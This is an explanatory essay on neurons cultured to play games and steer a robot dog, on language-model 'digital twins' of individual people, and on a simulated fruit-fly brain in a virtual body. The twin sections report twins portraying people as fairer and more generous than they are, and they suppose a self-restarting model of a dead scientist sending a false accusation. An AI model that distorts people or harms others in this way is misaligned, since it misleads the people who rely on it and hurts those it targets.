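The shuffled row uses the recordings from the best settings, but with each region assigned to a different action. The improvement disappears, so it depended on the cells firing in the right places, not just firing more. The result for fluid alone shows that the electronics weren't solving the task without the cells.

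These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the best 1% by score, and some of those scores will have been lucky. Shuffling doesn't remove this problem, since they picked the recordings for doing well under the original arrangement. Among the best 10% of settings, the match rose only from 35% to 42%. Zhou and colleagues also saw learning when they tried the successful settings on different cultures in different sessions, which is better evidence against luck. So the neurons probably did learn something, but after 150 steps even the best still chose the wrong action nearly half the time.

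### Neurons against a Deep Q-Network

Zhou and colleagues also compared the neurons with a Deep Q-Network, a reinforcement learning program that estimates how much reward each action will bring. With the same number of steps, the neurons scored 1.18 times as high as the program in the single long episode and 1.25 times as high in the five short ones. The program needed at least four times as many episodes to match the neurons.

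The comparison is fair in some ways. The researchers tried around 9,500 settings for the program, tuned it for this short contest, and compared the best results on each side.

But a Deep Q-Network is a weak baseline when experience is scarce. This one could learn from each step only once, whereas such programs often store their experiences and reuse them many times. When the researchers let it train for up to 1,000 episodes, it reached about 75% of the maximum score. The neurons were still improving when the trial ended, so nobody knows how well they would do with more practice.

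The task is also very easy for other kinds of software. A programmer could solve it without any learning, by telling the creature to turn towards the odour and walk when the odour is ahead. A program that had to learn would need only a table of nine entries, one for each pairing of a sensor value with an action. Zhou and colleagues left out both approaches because they wanted to compare the neurons with something that learns in a more complicated way. That is a sensible reason, but the result shows only that neurons can learn from less experience than one particular algorithm.

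*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* had already compared cultures with deep reinforcement learning on the video game Pong. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, caution that reports of such fast learning depend on the task and need testing on a wider range of problems. They add that any claim about saving energy has to include the energy used to keep the cells alive. A typical CL1 draws about 23 watts, far less than a powerful workstation, but a Deep Q-Network as small as this one could run on an old phone.

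### From rat neurons to Pong

Biologists have grown neurons outside the body since the early 20th century. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, date electrode arrays to the 1970s and induced pluripotent stem cells to 2006. Between those dates, researchers mostly used neurons from animals, often rats. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, credit Shahaf and Marom with first showing, in the early 2000s, that a cultured network could learn from feedback. DeMarse and colleagues soon connected such networks to an outside task, and for the next two decades various groups used them to control robots and simulated bodies.

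The field became famous in 2022, when Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected human and mouse neurons to a simplified game of Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*). Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and firing in other regions moved the paddle up or down. The neurons got a brief, regular burst of pulses after a hit, but after a miss they got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation and the ball set off again in a random direction.

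This is based on the *free energy principle* of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, one of the paper's authors. The principle holds that living systems act to reduce surprise, the gap between what they predict and what they sense. If that is true of neurons in a dish, they should come to avoid whatever leads to random pulses. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan compares their situation to a world in which a can of drink sometimes turns into a chicken when you reach for it.

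Over 399 sessions, both the human and the mouse cultures kept the ball in play longer after the first five minutes than during them. Three controls didn't improve: dishes without cells, neurons that got no information about the ball, and a paddle that moved at random.

In a further experiment, some cultures got silence instead of random pulses after a miss, and for others the ball bounced back and the game went on. Only the cultures that got the full feedback improved significantly over time.

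Most of the argument was about the word "sentience" in the title. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which arguably covers a spam filter that learns from its mistakes. Seth avoids the word because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), 30 researchers described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Another objection, made on the sceptics' website The NESS (2022), is that Pong was a metaphor for the experiment, since one could draw the same inputs and outputs as many other games.

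Kagan and colleagues had a real result, but a less dramatic title would have suited it better. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, a neuroscientist called the work "super cool" but described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses.

Later demonstrations look more impressive but can be harder to interpret. In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of neurons playing the shooting game Doom. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) cites a warning from Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the software, that the decoder also learns and may learn to play the game without relying on the neurons. Cole made it possible to switch off parts of the system so that others could check for this. The grid experiment avoids the problem by keeping its decoder fixed.

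### Where the goals come from

The grid experiment suggests fairly clearly that human neurons don't by themselves give a robot a human outlook. Engineers chose what the sensor detects, which regions stand for which actions, what counts as a good result, and which pulses follow it. "Food" and "odour" are only names in a program. If the engineers had reversed the scoring, so that the regular bursts came when the creature moved away from the food, the same neurons would presumably have learned to avoid it.

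The Pong experiment supports this. Human neurons ended up slightly better at the game than mouse neurons, but both were learning to do the same thing. If human cells brought human goals with them, the two kinds of culture would probably have pursued different goals, and there is no sign that they did.

If the free energy principle is right, the neurons may have a preference of their own, for predictable input, which the engineers are only making use of. But mouse neurons would have the same preference, and an engineer could use it to train a robot for almost any purpose, including finding earthquake survivors or chasing them. It also isn't much like a human value, since people often enjoy being surprised, for example by detective novels.

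Unlike the simulated agents of Yoshida and Man, which had to eat to keep going, the neurons gain nothing from reaching the food. A pump, or a person changing the fluid by hand, supplies their real nutrients whatever their score. The cells can die, so they have something to lose, but their performance on the task doesn't affect whether they survive.

This doesn't rule out lab-grown tissue ever having human values. People get theirs from a brain with a particular structure and from years of living with others, and a cell culture has neither. Copying the wiring of an existing brain might preserve some of that brain's goals, but growing new neurons from a skin cell does not.

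The robot dog is artificial by Himma's test, but it is far from a full ethical agent. If it swerved around a sleeping cat, it would do so because someone had arranged for the cat to affect the pulses. A language model in a plastic case has no human cells, but it is a much better candidate for moral judgment.

### Whether a culture could be wronged

Neurons might be able to suffer even if they can't do wrong. Milford and colleagues think the Pong cultures may well not have been conscious, but that refined versions very possibly could be. They judge the system by the theory its makers used, and warn that its design risks creating artificial suffering. If the free energy principle is right, the neurons work to avoid random pulses, and the training delivers these after every mistake, which might be unpleasant for a culture that could feel.

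When Kagan and colleagues replaced the random pulses with silence, the cultures did better than those with no feedback, but they didn't improve significantly during a session. Researchers therefore can't expect a gentler substitute to produce the same results as the pulses.

Testing for consciousness directly is difficult. One way doctors test unresponsive patients is to disturb the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate how complex its response is. Milford and colleagues doubt that the Pong cultures had enough neurons to produce a high score, and add that nobody would know how to interpret the score, since even human infants score differently from adults. The number of neurons isn't all that matters either, since the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has a huge number of them but seems to matter much less for consciousness than the circuits linking the cortex with the thalamus, deeper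 inside.

Organoids are more worrying than flat cultures because they develop more like a brain. Milford and colleagues cite work that found electrical activity in some organoids very similar to that of premature babies' brains. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, reports that organoids about a millimetre wide processed touch information from Braille characters, with up to 83% accuracy when combined. Results like this weaken the argument, once made by some ethicists, that organoids matter less because they have no inputs or outputs.

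One proposal is to start from how a system handles information. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, which Kagan co-wrote with the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others, sorts systems into three classes:

- **Class I** systems only react. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, whatever happened yesterday.
- **Class II** systems have a memory that affects their response, but the rule they follow never changes.
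- **Class III** systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done before.

Under the proposal, only a Class III system can be an agent. This class includes networks of living neurons, but also some artificial neural networks and an electronic component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. For moral status, Kagan and colleagues require *conscious* agency, citing self-consciousness and having preferences or values that guide action as examples of what matters.

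This standard seems too strict. If tissue could feel pain, hurting it for no reason would surely be wrong even if it couldn't form any plan. For a culture in a dish, suffering is the more urgent question. The three classes help describe what a culture does, but they don't help much in finding out whether it feels pain.

Researchers also disagree about how cautious to be. Milford and colleagues want researchers to proceed carefully even without evidence of consciousness. In an earlier reply to a different paper on the ethics of organoids, Kagan and colleagues argued that banning such research could be unethical because its benefits would be lost. Both positions can be right. The present cultures are probably too simple to justify stopping work on brain diseases, but that may change as cultures get larger and better organised, so the question should be revisited as they do.

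### Donors and research rules

The neurons in a CL1 come from the skin or blood of adult donors, according to hi-tech.ua's *Cortical Labs’ first biological PC has human neurons and silicon chip*. A donor may have agreed to medical research in general without imagining that their cells would steer a robot or play a shooting game. The stem cells used to grow the neurons also keep multiplying, so one donation can supply many machines. All the cultures in the grid experiment came from two cell lines. Cortical Labs is already expanding. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) describes a rack of 20 CL1s that the company and its partners unveiled in Singapore in August 2026.

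Whether donors should mind their neurons steering a robot is partly a matter of taste. The neurons have none of the donor's memories or opinions, so in that respect the robot is no more a version of the donor than a patient who received their blood. But people can reasonably care about how others use parts of their bodies, and asking them takes little effort. A good consent form would state plainly that a company might sell the cells, that they might control machines, and whether the donor can withdraw later.

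In 2023 Milford and colleagues found few robust ethical guidelines for organoid research. Local ethics committees applied the ordinary rules of science, while the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and the Human Brain Project in Europe had begun more specific work. Open questions included consent, ownership and what to do with the tissue after an experiment. Three years later the field still seems to lack common rules. Barros and colleagues want major research sites to adopt safety and data-governance checklists in the medium term. In the shorter term, they want laboratories to publish their raw recordings and stimulation methods, and to report results from several separate cultures. Those steps are mainly meant to make results reproducible, but they would also help outsiders judge what had been done to a culture.

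### Who answers for the robot dog

If a robot dog of this kind knocked over a toddler, the blame could fall on the people who designed the feedback, those who built the robot, and whoever let it loose near children. Nobody could sensibly blame the neurons, which were unaware of the child, or the donor, who had no control over the robot.

Deciding between them could be harder than with an ordinary robot. Barros and colleagues point out that when software and living tissue both adapt, it becomes difficult to explain a change in performance or assign responsibility for what the system does. In a system like Cole's, an investigator might not know whether the neurons or the decoder had determined the robot's direction.

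The neurons are also unreliable. Under the worst settings in the grid experiment, the cultures got further from the right answers with practice. An engineer who knows this can't use the neurons' unpredictability as an excuse, any more than someone who releases unpredictable software can.

The cells in a CL1 live for up to six months. A robot that ran on them would then need a new culture, with different connections and none of the old one's learning. A safety test of the first culture would reveal little about the second, so whoever replaced the neurons would have to test the robot again before letting it near anyone.

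## A language model made to imitate one person

A language model made to imitate one person works from a record of what that person said, wrote or answered. Researchers usually call such a model a *digital twin*. It has no human cells, unlike the neurons that steer Cortical Labs' robot dog, which carry a donor's genes but not the donor's opinions. A digital twin is artificial by Himma's test and has the same claim to moral agency, if any, as the underlying language model, though the record might add the morality of the person being imitated.

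### Prompts, fine-tuning and dossiers

The simplest method is to put the record, such as an interview transcript or a list of survey answers, in the prompt (the text a model reads before it answers). The builder then tells the model to reply as that person and asks a question. Alternatively, the model can draw on a database of the person's words. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) did this with the social media posts of members of Congress, and the models wrote new posts largely indistinguishable from real ones.

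Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the person's writings until it tends to predict the words that person would use. In the best-known early example, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a model now long outdated, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his permission. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. Dennett told Vice, for *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, that he would happily sign a few of the model's answers and that a few others were nonsense.

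The most laborious method is *sideloading*, in which someone compiles a long dossier and keeps correcting the model that uses it. Alexey Turchin (2024), in *Sideloading*, recommends three files. The first holds the facts that best predict everyday behaviour, such as age and native language. The second holds facts the person recalls only when asked, such as the name of a school literature teacher, and the model searches it when needed. The third contains chat logs, which show the person's style. The person then talks to the model and adds instructions such as "be less rude". After about a month's work on a model of himself, Turchin estimated that it got 70% of the facts and 20% of his "vibe" right, and produced almost no brilliant insights.

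### How often the answers match

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest interview-based test. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, including the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and played five economic games for real money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else.

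The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each participant and withheld the answers it had to predict. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common survey answer, or average game choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
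| Model with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Together, the interview and the other answers closed about two thirds of the gap on the survey between the demographic guess and the person's own consistency. Some of this was retrieval, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they gave the model information it could use to infer the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

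Twins did much worse in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The team built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only a person's demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 from demographics alone.

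A twin can rank people correctly without predicting their answers more accurately than a demographic model does. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might guess 3 for both, while a twin might guess 3 and 5. Both are off by one point each time, but only the twin puts the second person higher. Low error can also mislead, because a model that gives everyone a typical answer will be roughly right about most people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, therefore warns that low average error is not by itself evidence of individualized behaviour.

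Twins also seem to be too consistent. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports an analysis by Florès of twins built from the same 500 questions. A few facts about a person predicted the twin's answers better than the person's own. For example, a churchgoing conservative's twin is less likely than the real person to give an answer that surprises a pollster.

Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview or with other survey questions, so repeated questions don't explain their better results. The kind of test may still explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a well-known survey, whereas Peng and colleagues, who warn that such surveys may overlap with a model's training data, included newly designed material in their 19 studies. The choice of model may also matter, although Peng and colleagues tried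 several newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, and performance stayed modest. Park and colleagues did show that a twin can do better than a generic model. With the interview and survey answers, its replies matched the real person's 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a model told nothing about the person.

### Twins and moral choices

Language models can predict *average* moral judgments well. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a result in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. Few studies seem to have tested directly whether a twin makes the same moral choices as the person it imitates. The economic games are probably the closest substitute, since they measure what people do when generosity costs them money.

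The two-hour interview did not help the model predict choices that affected people's earnings. No version of the prompted model predicted these choices better than the average choice did, and the versions with more information tracked individuals slightly less closely. The model's choices stayed too close to the one that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

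In surveys the error can go the other way. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more likely than the real people to answer that others are fair and trustworthy, and to express willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. The twins also predicted answers less accurately when one answer was clearly socially desirable. A twin like this would make the person seem better than they are, which is a serious fault if it is used to predict how that person would act.

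The person being imitated may not have fixed answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Over three to five sessions, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to have simplified their way of deciding, while others were inconsistent.

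Suppose a woman gives the kidney to the parent on Monday, but on Friday gives it to the patient who would gain more years of life. She may have been tired on Monday, or she may have thought about it and changed her mind. She can say which answer she now stands by, but a twin made from one afternoon's interview can only guess, because it can't distinguish a tired answer from a change of mind.

### Answers without the reasons

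In medicine, the difference between answers and reasons could decide whether someone lives. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Earp and colleagues, proposes fine-tuning a model on the digital records of a patient who can no longer communicate. Doctors and relatives could then ask it which treatment the patient would have wanted.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a prediction has to be justified as well as accurate. If the patient once told her sister in an email that she would never want to live on a ventilator, the family can read the email and don't need a model. Fine-tuning would also lose whether she was joking, whom she was talking to and how long ago it was. If she left nothing relevant, the model will still answer in her tone of voice, but it will have filled the gap with patterns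 from other people's writing. It might predict from her Chinese takeaway orders and the horror films she watched that she would refuse life support. Even if that prediction were correct, it would not be based on her values.

Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds the patient's own statements and shows them with their dates and context. This is a good proposal, but the dilemma is slightly oversimplified. The evidence of what someone values may be spread across thousands of messages, none of them decisive, and a close friend would weigh it all together. A model could help with that if it showed which passages it had relied on. Its role would then be to describe the patient's values, with no authority to decide for her.

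A moral commitment involves even more than having reasons. A man who gave up meat after working in a slaughterhouse will decline a steak, and so will his twin, because the transcript indicates that he would. But the man remembers the slaughterhouse, and he has sat through some awkward dinners to keep his resolution. If a company began selling meat grown without animals, he could ask himself whether his reason still applied. The twin could write a plausible paragraph about that, but the same underlying model would defend eating meat just as fluently if someone gave it a butcher's transcript.

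On Semler's view, the twin's lack of feelings wouldn't by itself prevent it from having a commitment. A bigger problem is how easily someone can swap the transcript, because a commitment that disappears when somebody edits a file is hardly the twin's own.

### Whether enough detail would fix the person

Some people think these faults come from having too little data. *behavior cloning for alignment and immortality* proposes training models on huge amounts of first-person video, and suggests that this might allow a type of "digital immortality". Turchin thinks that, in theory, every method of modelling a mind must eventually produce the same behaviour. This is reasonable as far as behaviour goes. To predict a person correctly in every possible situation, a model would probably need something that worked very much like that person's values.

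The philosopher Ned Block made the classic objection that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee a mind. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts, he imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose makers had spent years programming in a good answer to anything a judge might ask. It would talk like an intelligent person, but only by looking up replies.

Nobody could build Blockhead, because the list of possible conversations is far too long. A language model has to compress what it learns. A commenter on *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* argues that compression leads the model away from reproducing a person's mind, though one might hope that reproducing the mind is the best way to compress the person's behaviour. When Balzac wrote about a character weeping over his dead lover, he may have felt a little of the grief, but he was also drinking coffee and thinking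 about his sentences. He had a simpler way of producing the words than being heartbroken. A language model has probably learned an even simpler way that involves no feeling.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likewise find it useful to think of language models as actors or authors who can simulate characters. On this view, a twin is a character, and the remorse it expresses is no better evidence that the model feels remorse than an actor's tears are evidence of the actor's own guilt.

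Imitating a person starts from their behaviour, whereas copying them, as whole brain emulation would try to do, starts from the mechanism that produced that behaviour. Similarly, tides can be predicted from old harbour records or from the moon and the shape of the seabed. Both methods may predict next Tuesday's tides correctly, but only the second will still work if a new breakwater changes the harbour.

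Current language-model twins match people's answers on a standard attitude survey fairly well but do badly in newly designed studies and in games with real money. For now, the evidence better supports the view that a twin is a portrait of the person rather than a copy. More data should make the twin more accurate and might one day make its behaviour very hard to tell from the person's, but that would not show that it had the person's feelings.

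A twin that kept learning could also become less like the person it imitates. In *Digital me ontology and ethics*, Kocarev and Koteska (2020) argue that a "digital me" would not be a person's double, and that one able to learn morally could develop an ethics quite different from human ethics.

### Who answers for a model of a dead man

Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist, died suddenly in September 2022. In early 2026 an acquaintance built a model of him from a 4,000-page dossier of messages, scientific papers and his mother's memories. His mother, who holds the rights to his data, gave permission. Kiriluk never did, though *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* appeals to his "counterfactual permission", a guess that he would have agreed.

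Besides chatting, the model restarts itself every half hour to plan its next action. According to an overview written by the AI that programmed it, it produced nine articles in its first 22 days, and it can write to colleagues if someone approves the message. It also produces complaints of itching legs and high blood sugar. A program picks these symptoms by a weighted random draw, so the complaints are not evidence that anyone feels ill. Once the program has picked diabetes, it can't pick it again for 25 replies.

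Suppose the model sent a former colleague a cruel and false accusation. Kiriluk could not be to blame, because he was dead and had no say in it. Blaming the model would make no more sense than blaming the language models it runs on. The builder is the obvious candidate, because the builder chose the model's goals and instructions and has to correct its errors every day. Half of what the programming AI did surprised the builder, but by Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, that does not excuse someone who keeps the system running. The system gives extra weight to what six trusted people tell it, so a friend who lied to it would also be partly to blame for the accusation.

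Peng and colleagues mention twins that might negotiate or date on someone's behalf. A living person who used a twin this way would be responsible for its promises, much as an employer is responsible for a sales representative's.

The dead can't correct a model's imitation of them. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) asks whether simulating people without their consent violates their dignity or privacy, even after death. It also suggests that such simulations could do some good, for example in a version of the exercise in which a grieving person talks to an empty chair. In that setting, the patient and the therapist both know they are using a kind of fiction.

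In 2025 an Arizona court let an AI avatar of a murder victim address the person who had shot him, and the avatar offered words of forgiveness. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) reports that the judge said he "loved that AI", and warns that people may start to treat an avatar's words as carrying the dead person's authority. The family may well have been right about what he would have said, but nobody else can forgive a killer on the victim's behalf, so a judge should treat the avatar's words as a statement from the family.

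## A fruit fly's brain simulated in a virtual body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had copied a fruit fly's brain by whole brain emulation, which nobody has come close to doing for a human brain. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's chief executive called the result "a real uploaded animal". The company's video shows a virtual fly crossing a sandpit towards slices of banana. The fly stops to groom off some dust, then walks on and starts to eat, while lights flicker in a picture of its brain.

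A copied brain might keep some of its goals, so it matters how much of this fly's behaviour came from a fly.

### How the brain model works

The simulation starts from FlyWire, a connectome, or wiring map, of the brain of one adult female fruit fly. Researchers cut her brain into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The map covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

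In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a working model of 127,400 of these neurons. To turn the map into a simulation, they had to settle how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and when a neuron fires. Philip Shiu now leads engineering at Eon.

The simulation bases the strength of each connection between neurons on its number of synapses. If neuron A has 100 synapses onto B and 10 onto C, A affects B ten times as strongly as it affects C.

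Shiu and colleagues used software that predicts from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. About 55% of neurons probably release acetylcholine, which the model treats as excitatory. Another 38% probably release glutamate or GABA, which it treats as inhibitory. The remaining 7% use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which the model also treats as excitatory, though they expect it to represent these neurons less well.

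For firing, they used one of the simplest models in neuroscience, the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron. It works a bit like a leaky bucket that tips over when it is full. Input raises the neuron's voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and if it reaches a threshold the neuron fires a spike and resets. With time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts, the equations are:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

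dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at −52, and g is the input it is receiving. Shortly after an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 for every synapse between the two if the upstream neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The first equation makes v follow the input while leaking back to −52. The second makes the input fade within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

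Suppose A has 100 excitatory synapses onto B, which is at rest. When A fires once, B's input jumps by 27.5. B's voltage climbs for about 9 milliseconds and peaks at −47.7. This is a rise of 4.3, less than the 7 required to fire, so B does not fire. If A fires twice, 10 milliseconds apart, the second input arrives before the effect of the first has faded, and B fires about 3 milliseconds later. If A keeps firing but only every 50 milliseconds, B never fires.

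If A were inhibitory, one spike would push B down to −56.3. That wouldn't affect the rest of the brain, because B was already silent. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire constantly, so inhibition can quieten them. This simplification causes some of the model's mistakes.

### What the 95% and the 91% measure

Shiu and colleagues tuned only one constant, the 0.275. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum. MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They then tested predictions that they had not tuned the model to get right.

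In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted whether MN9 fired. They also bred flies in which red light would switch on the same neurons, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 also moved it, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This is probably the source of the claim in Eon's launch announcement, which appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, that the earlier model predicted motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy".

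The figure is high partly because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis, so always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 neuron types that moved the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

Andregg's announcement gives a different number for the uploaded fly, "91% behavior accuracy", but doesn't define it. The number probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, who had reported that 91% of their 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Those predictions concern such things as which neurons respond to sugar and what happens when someone activates or silences a particular cell. They include the 106 above, without which the agreement falls to 84%.

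If so, both percentages describe a brain model that had no body. Neither measures how often the virtual fly does what a real fly would do in the same situation, which is what most people would take "behavior accuracy" to mean. Eon's technical account of the virtual fly doesn't mention the 91% or describe a test that could have produced it.

The brain model was still a success. Sugar robustly activated MN9 in every simulation that used the true connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 after Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled them. The model also led to a discovery about a group of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to an attraction to salt. It predicted that these neurons would discourage a fly from extending its proboscis unless the sugar was strong enough, and experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

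The model's failures show some of its limits. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom appears to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, and the model's neurons are silent by default, so there is no activity to inhibit. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which probably works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Some of the model's successes depend on guesses about chemistry. If glutamate is set to excite neurons instead of inhibiting them, the model no longer predicts that bitter tastes discourage a fly from eating.

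### Connecting the brain to a body

Eon's contribution was to give this brain a body. It used NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real one. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes the current version, which has virtual eyes and antennae. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the two work together, in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

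1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a few output neurons and turns their firing into simple commands. One neuron type sets forward speed, two control turning, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
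4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model relies on walking controllers, which engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, to move the legs. In a living fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each should affect the body.

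Vision comes from a second published model, which simulates 64 types of visual neuron. Eon feeds that model's activity into the main brain model but admits that the visual input is currently somewhat "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does.

Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. If you know their positions, you can predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but here the virtual body also controls much of the fly's movement.

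### Objections to calling it an upload

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes this complaint at length. The foundation, which is itself working toward brain emulation, argues that a body that already knows how to walk can hide a brain model's errors, because its controllers will turn even a badly timed or random signal into a coordinated step. The virtual world may hide errors too. If the fly meets dust, a trail and food one after another, there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so nobody can tell whether the brain is choosing anything.

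A newsletter essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with a three-line script telling the fly to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. It also points out that a real fly coordinates its legs with about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, none of which Eon simulated.

Carboncopies also objects to the flickering lights. They show activity in the visual model, which its makers built from a template of the circuit and trained to perform a visual task, rather than copying a particular fly's visual system. The foundation adds that the simple neurons leave out chemistry and timing that a mind may need, and that announcing results on social media avoids peer review. It fears that hype could damage trust in the whole field, as it did with cold fusion, and cites claims about "sentient"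 neurons playing Pong as a recent example.

Eon has conceded much of this. Its technical account appeared two days after Andregg's announcement and lists most of the same gaps, including learning, hormones and states such as hunger. The account also says the simulated fly doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a real fly does. In *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

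Andregg has defended the word by saying that uploading comes in levels. The essay argues that by this standard Shiu and colleagues had already made a partial upload in 2024, as had anyone else who put real wiring into a model. The critics are right, because if the word covers every model with some anatomy in it, the public can't take it to mean that someone has copied an animal.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

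Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington showed how little lifelike walking proves. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a virtual fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. It worked like this:

1. The body's 148 sensors reported the angles of its legs and other parts, and how these were changing.
2. A program passed these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in a random mixture, so a signal about a knee might reach a neuron that normally detects smells.
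3. Activity spread through the worm's connectome.
4. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

Only the network in the last step was trained, using reinforcement learning to match recordings of real flies, while the worm's connections stayed fixed. The simulated fly walked realistically, with convincing joint angles and leg coordination. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model reveals nothing about the biology of worms or flies.

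They also say that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they didn't test this. The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews in August 2026, and one reviewer asked for that test or one with the worm's connections shuffled. Another doubted that the model was entirely meaningless, because worms wriggle rhythmically and their circuits might be supplying a rhythm useful for walking. This reviewer also suspected that the same result would be harder to get with a task such as finding one's way by sight.

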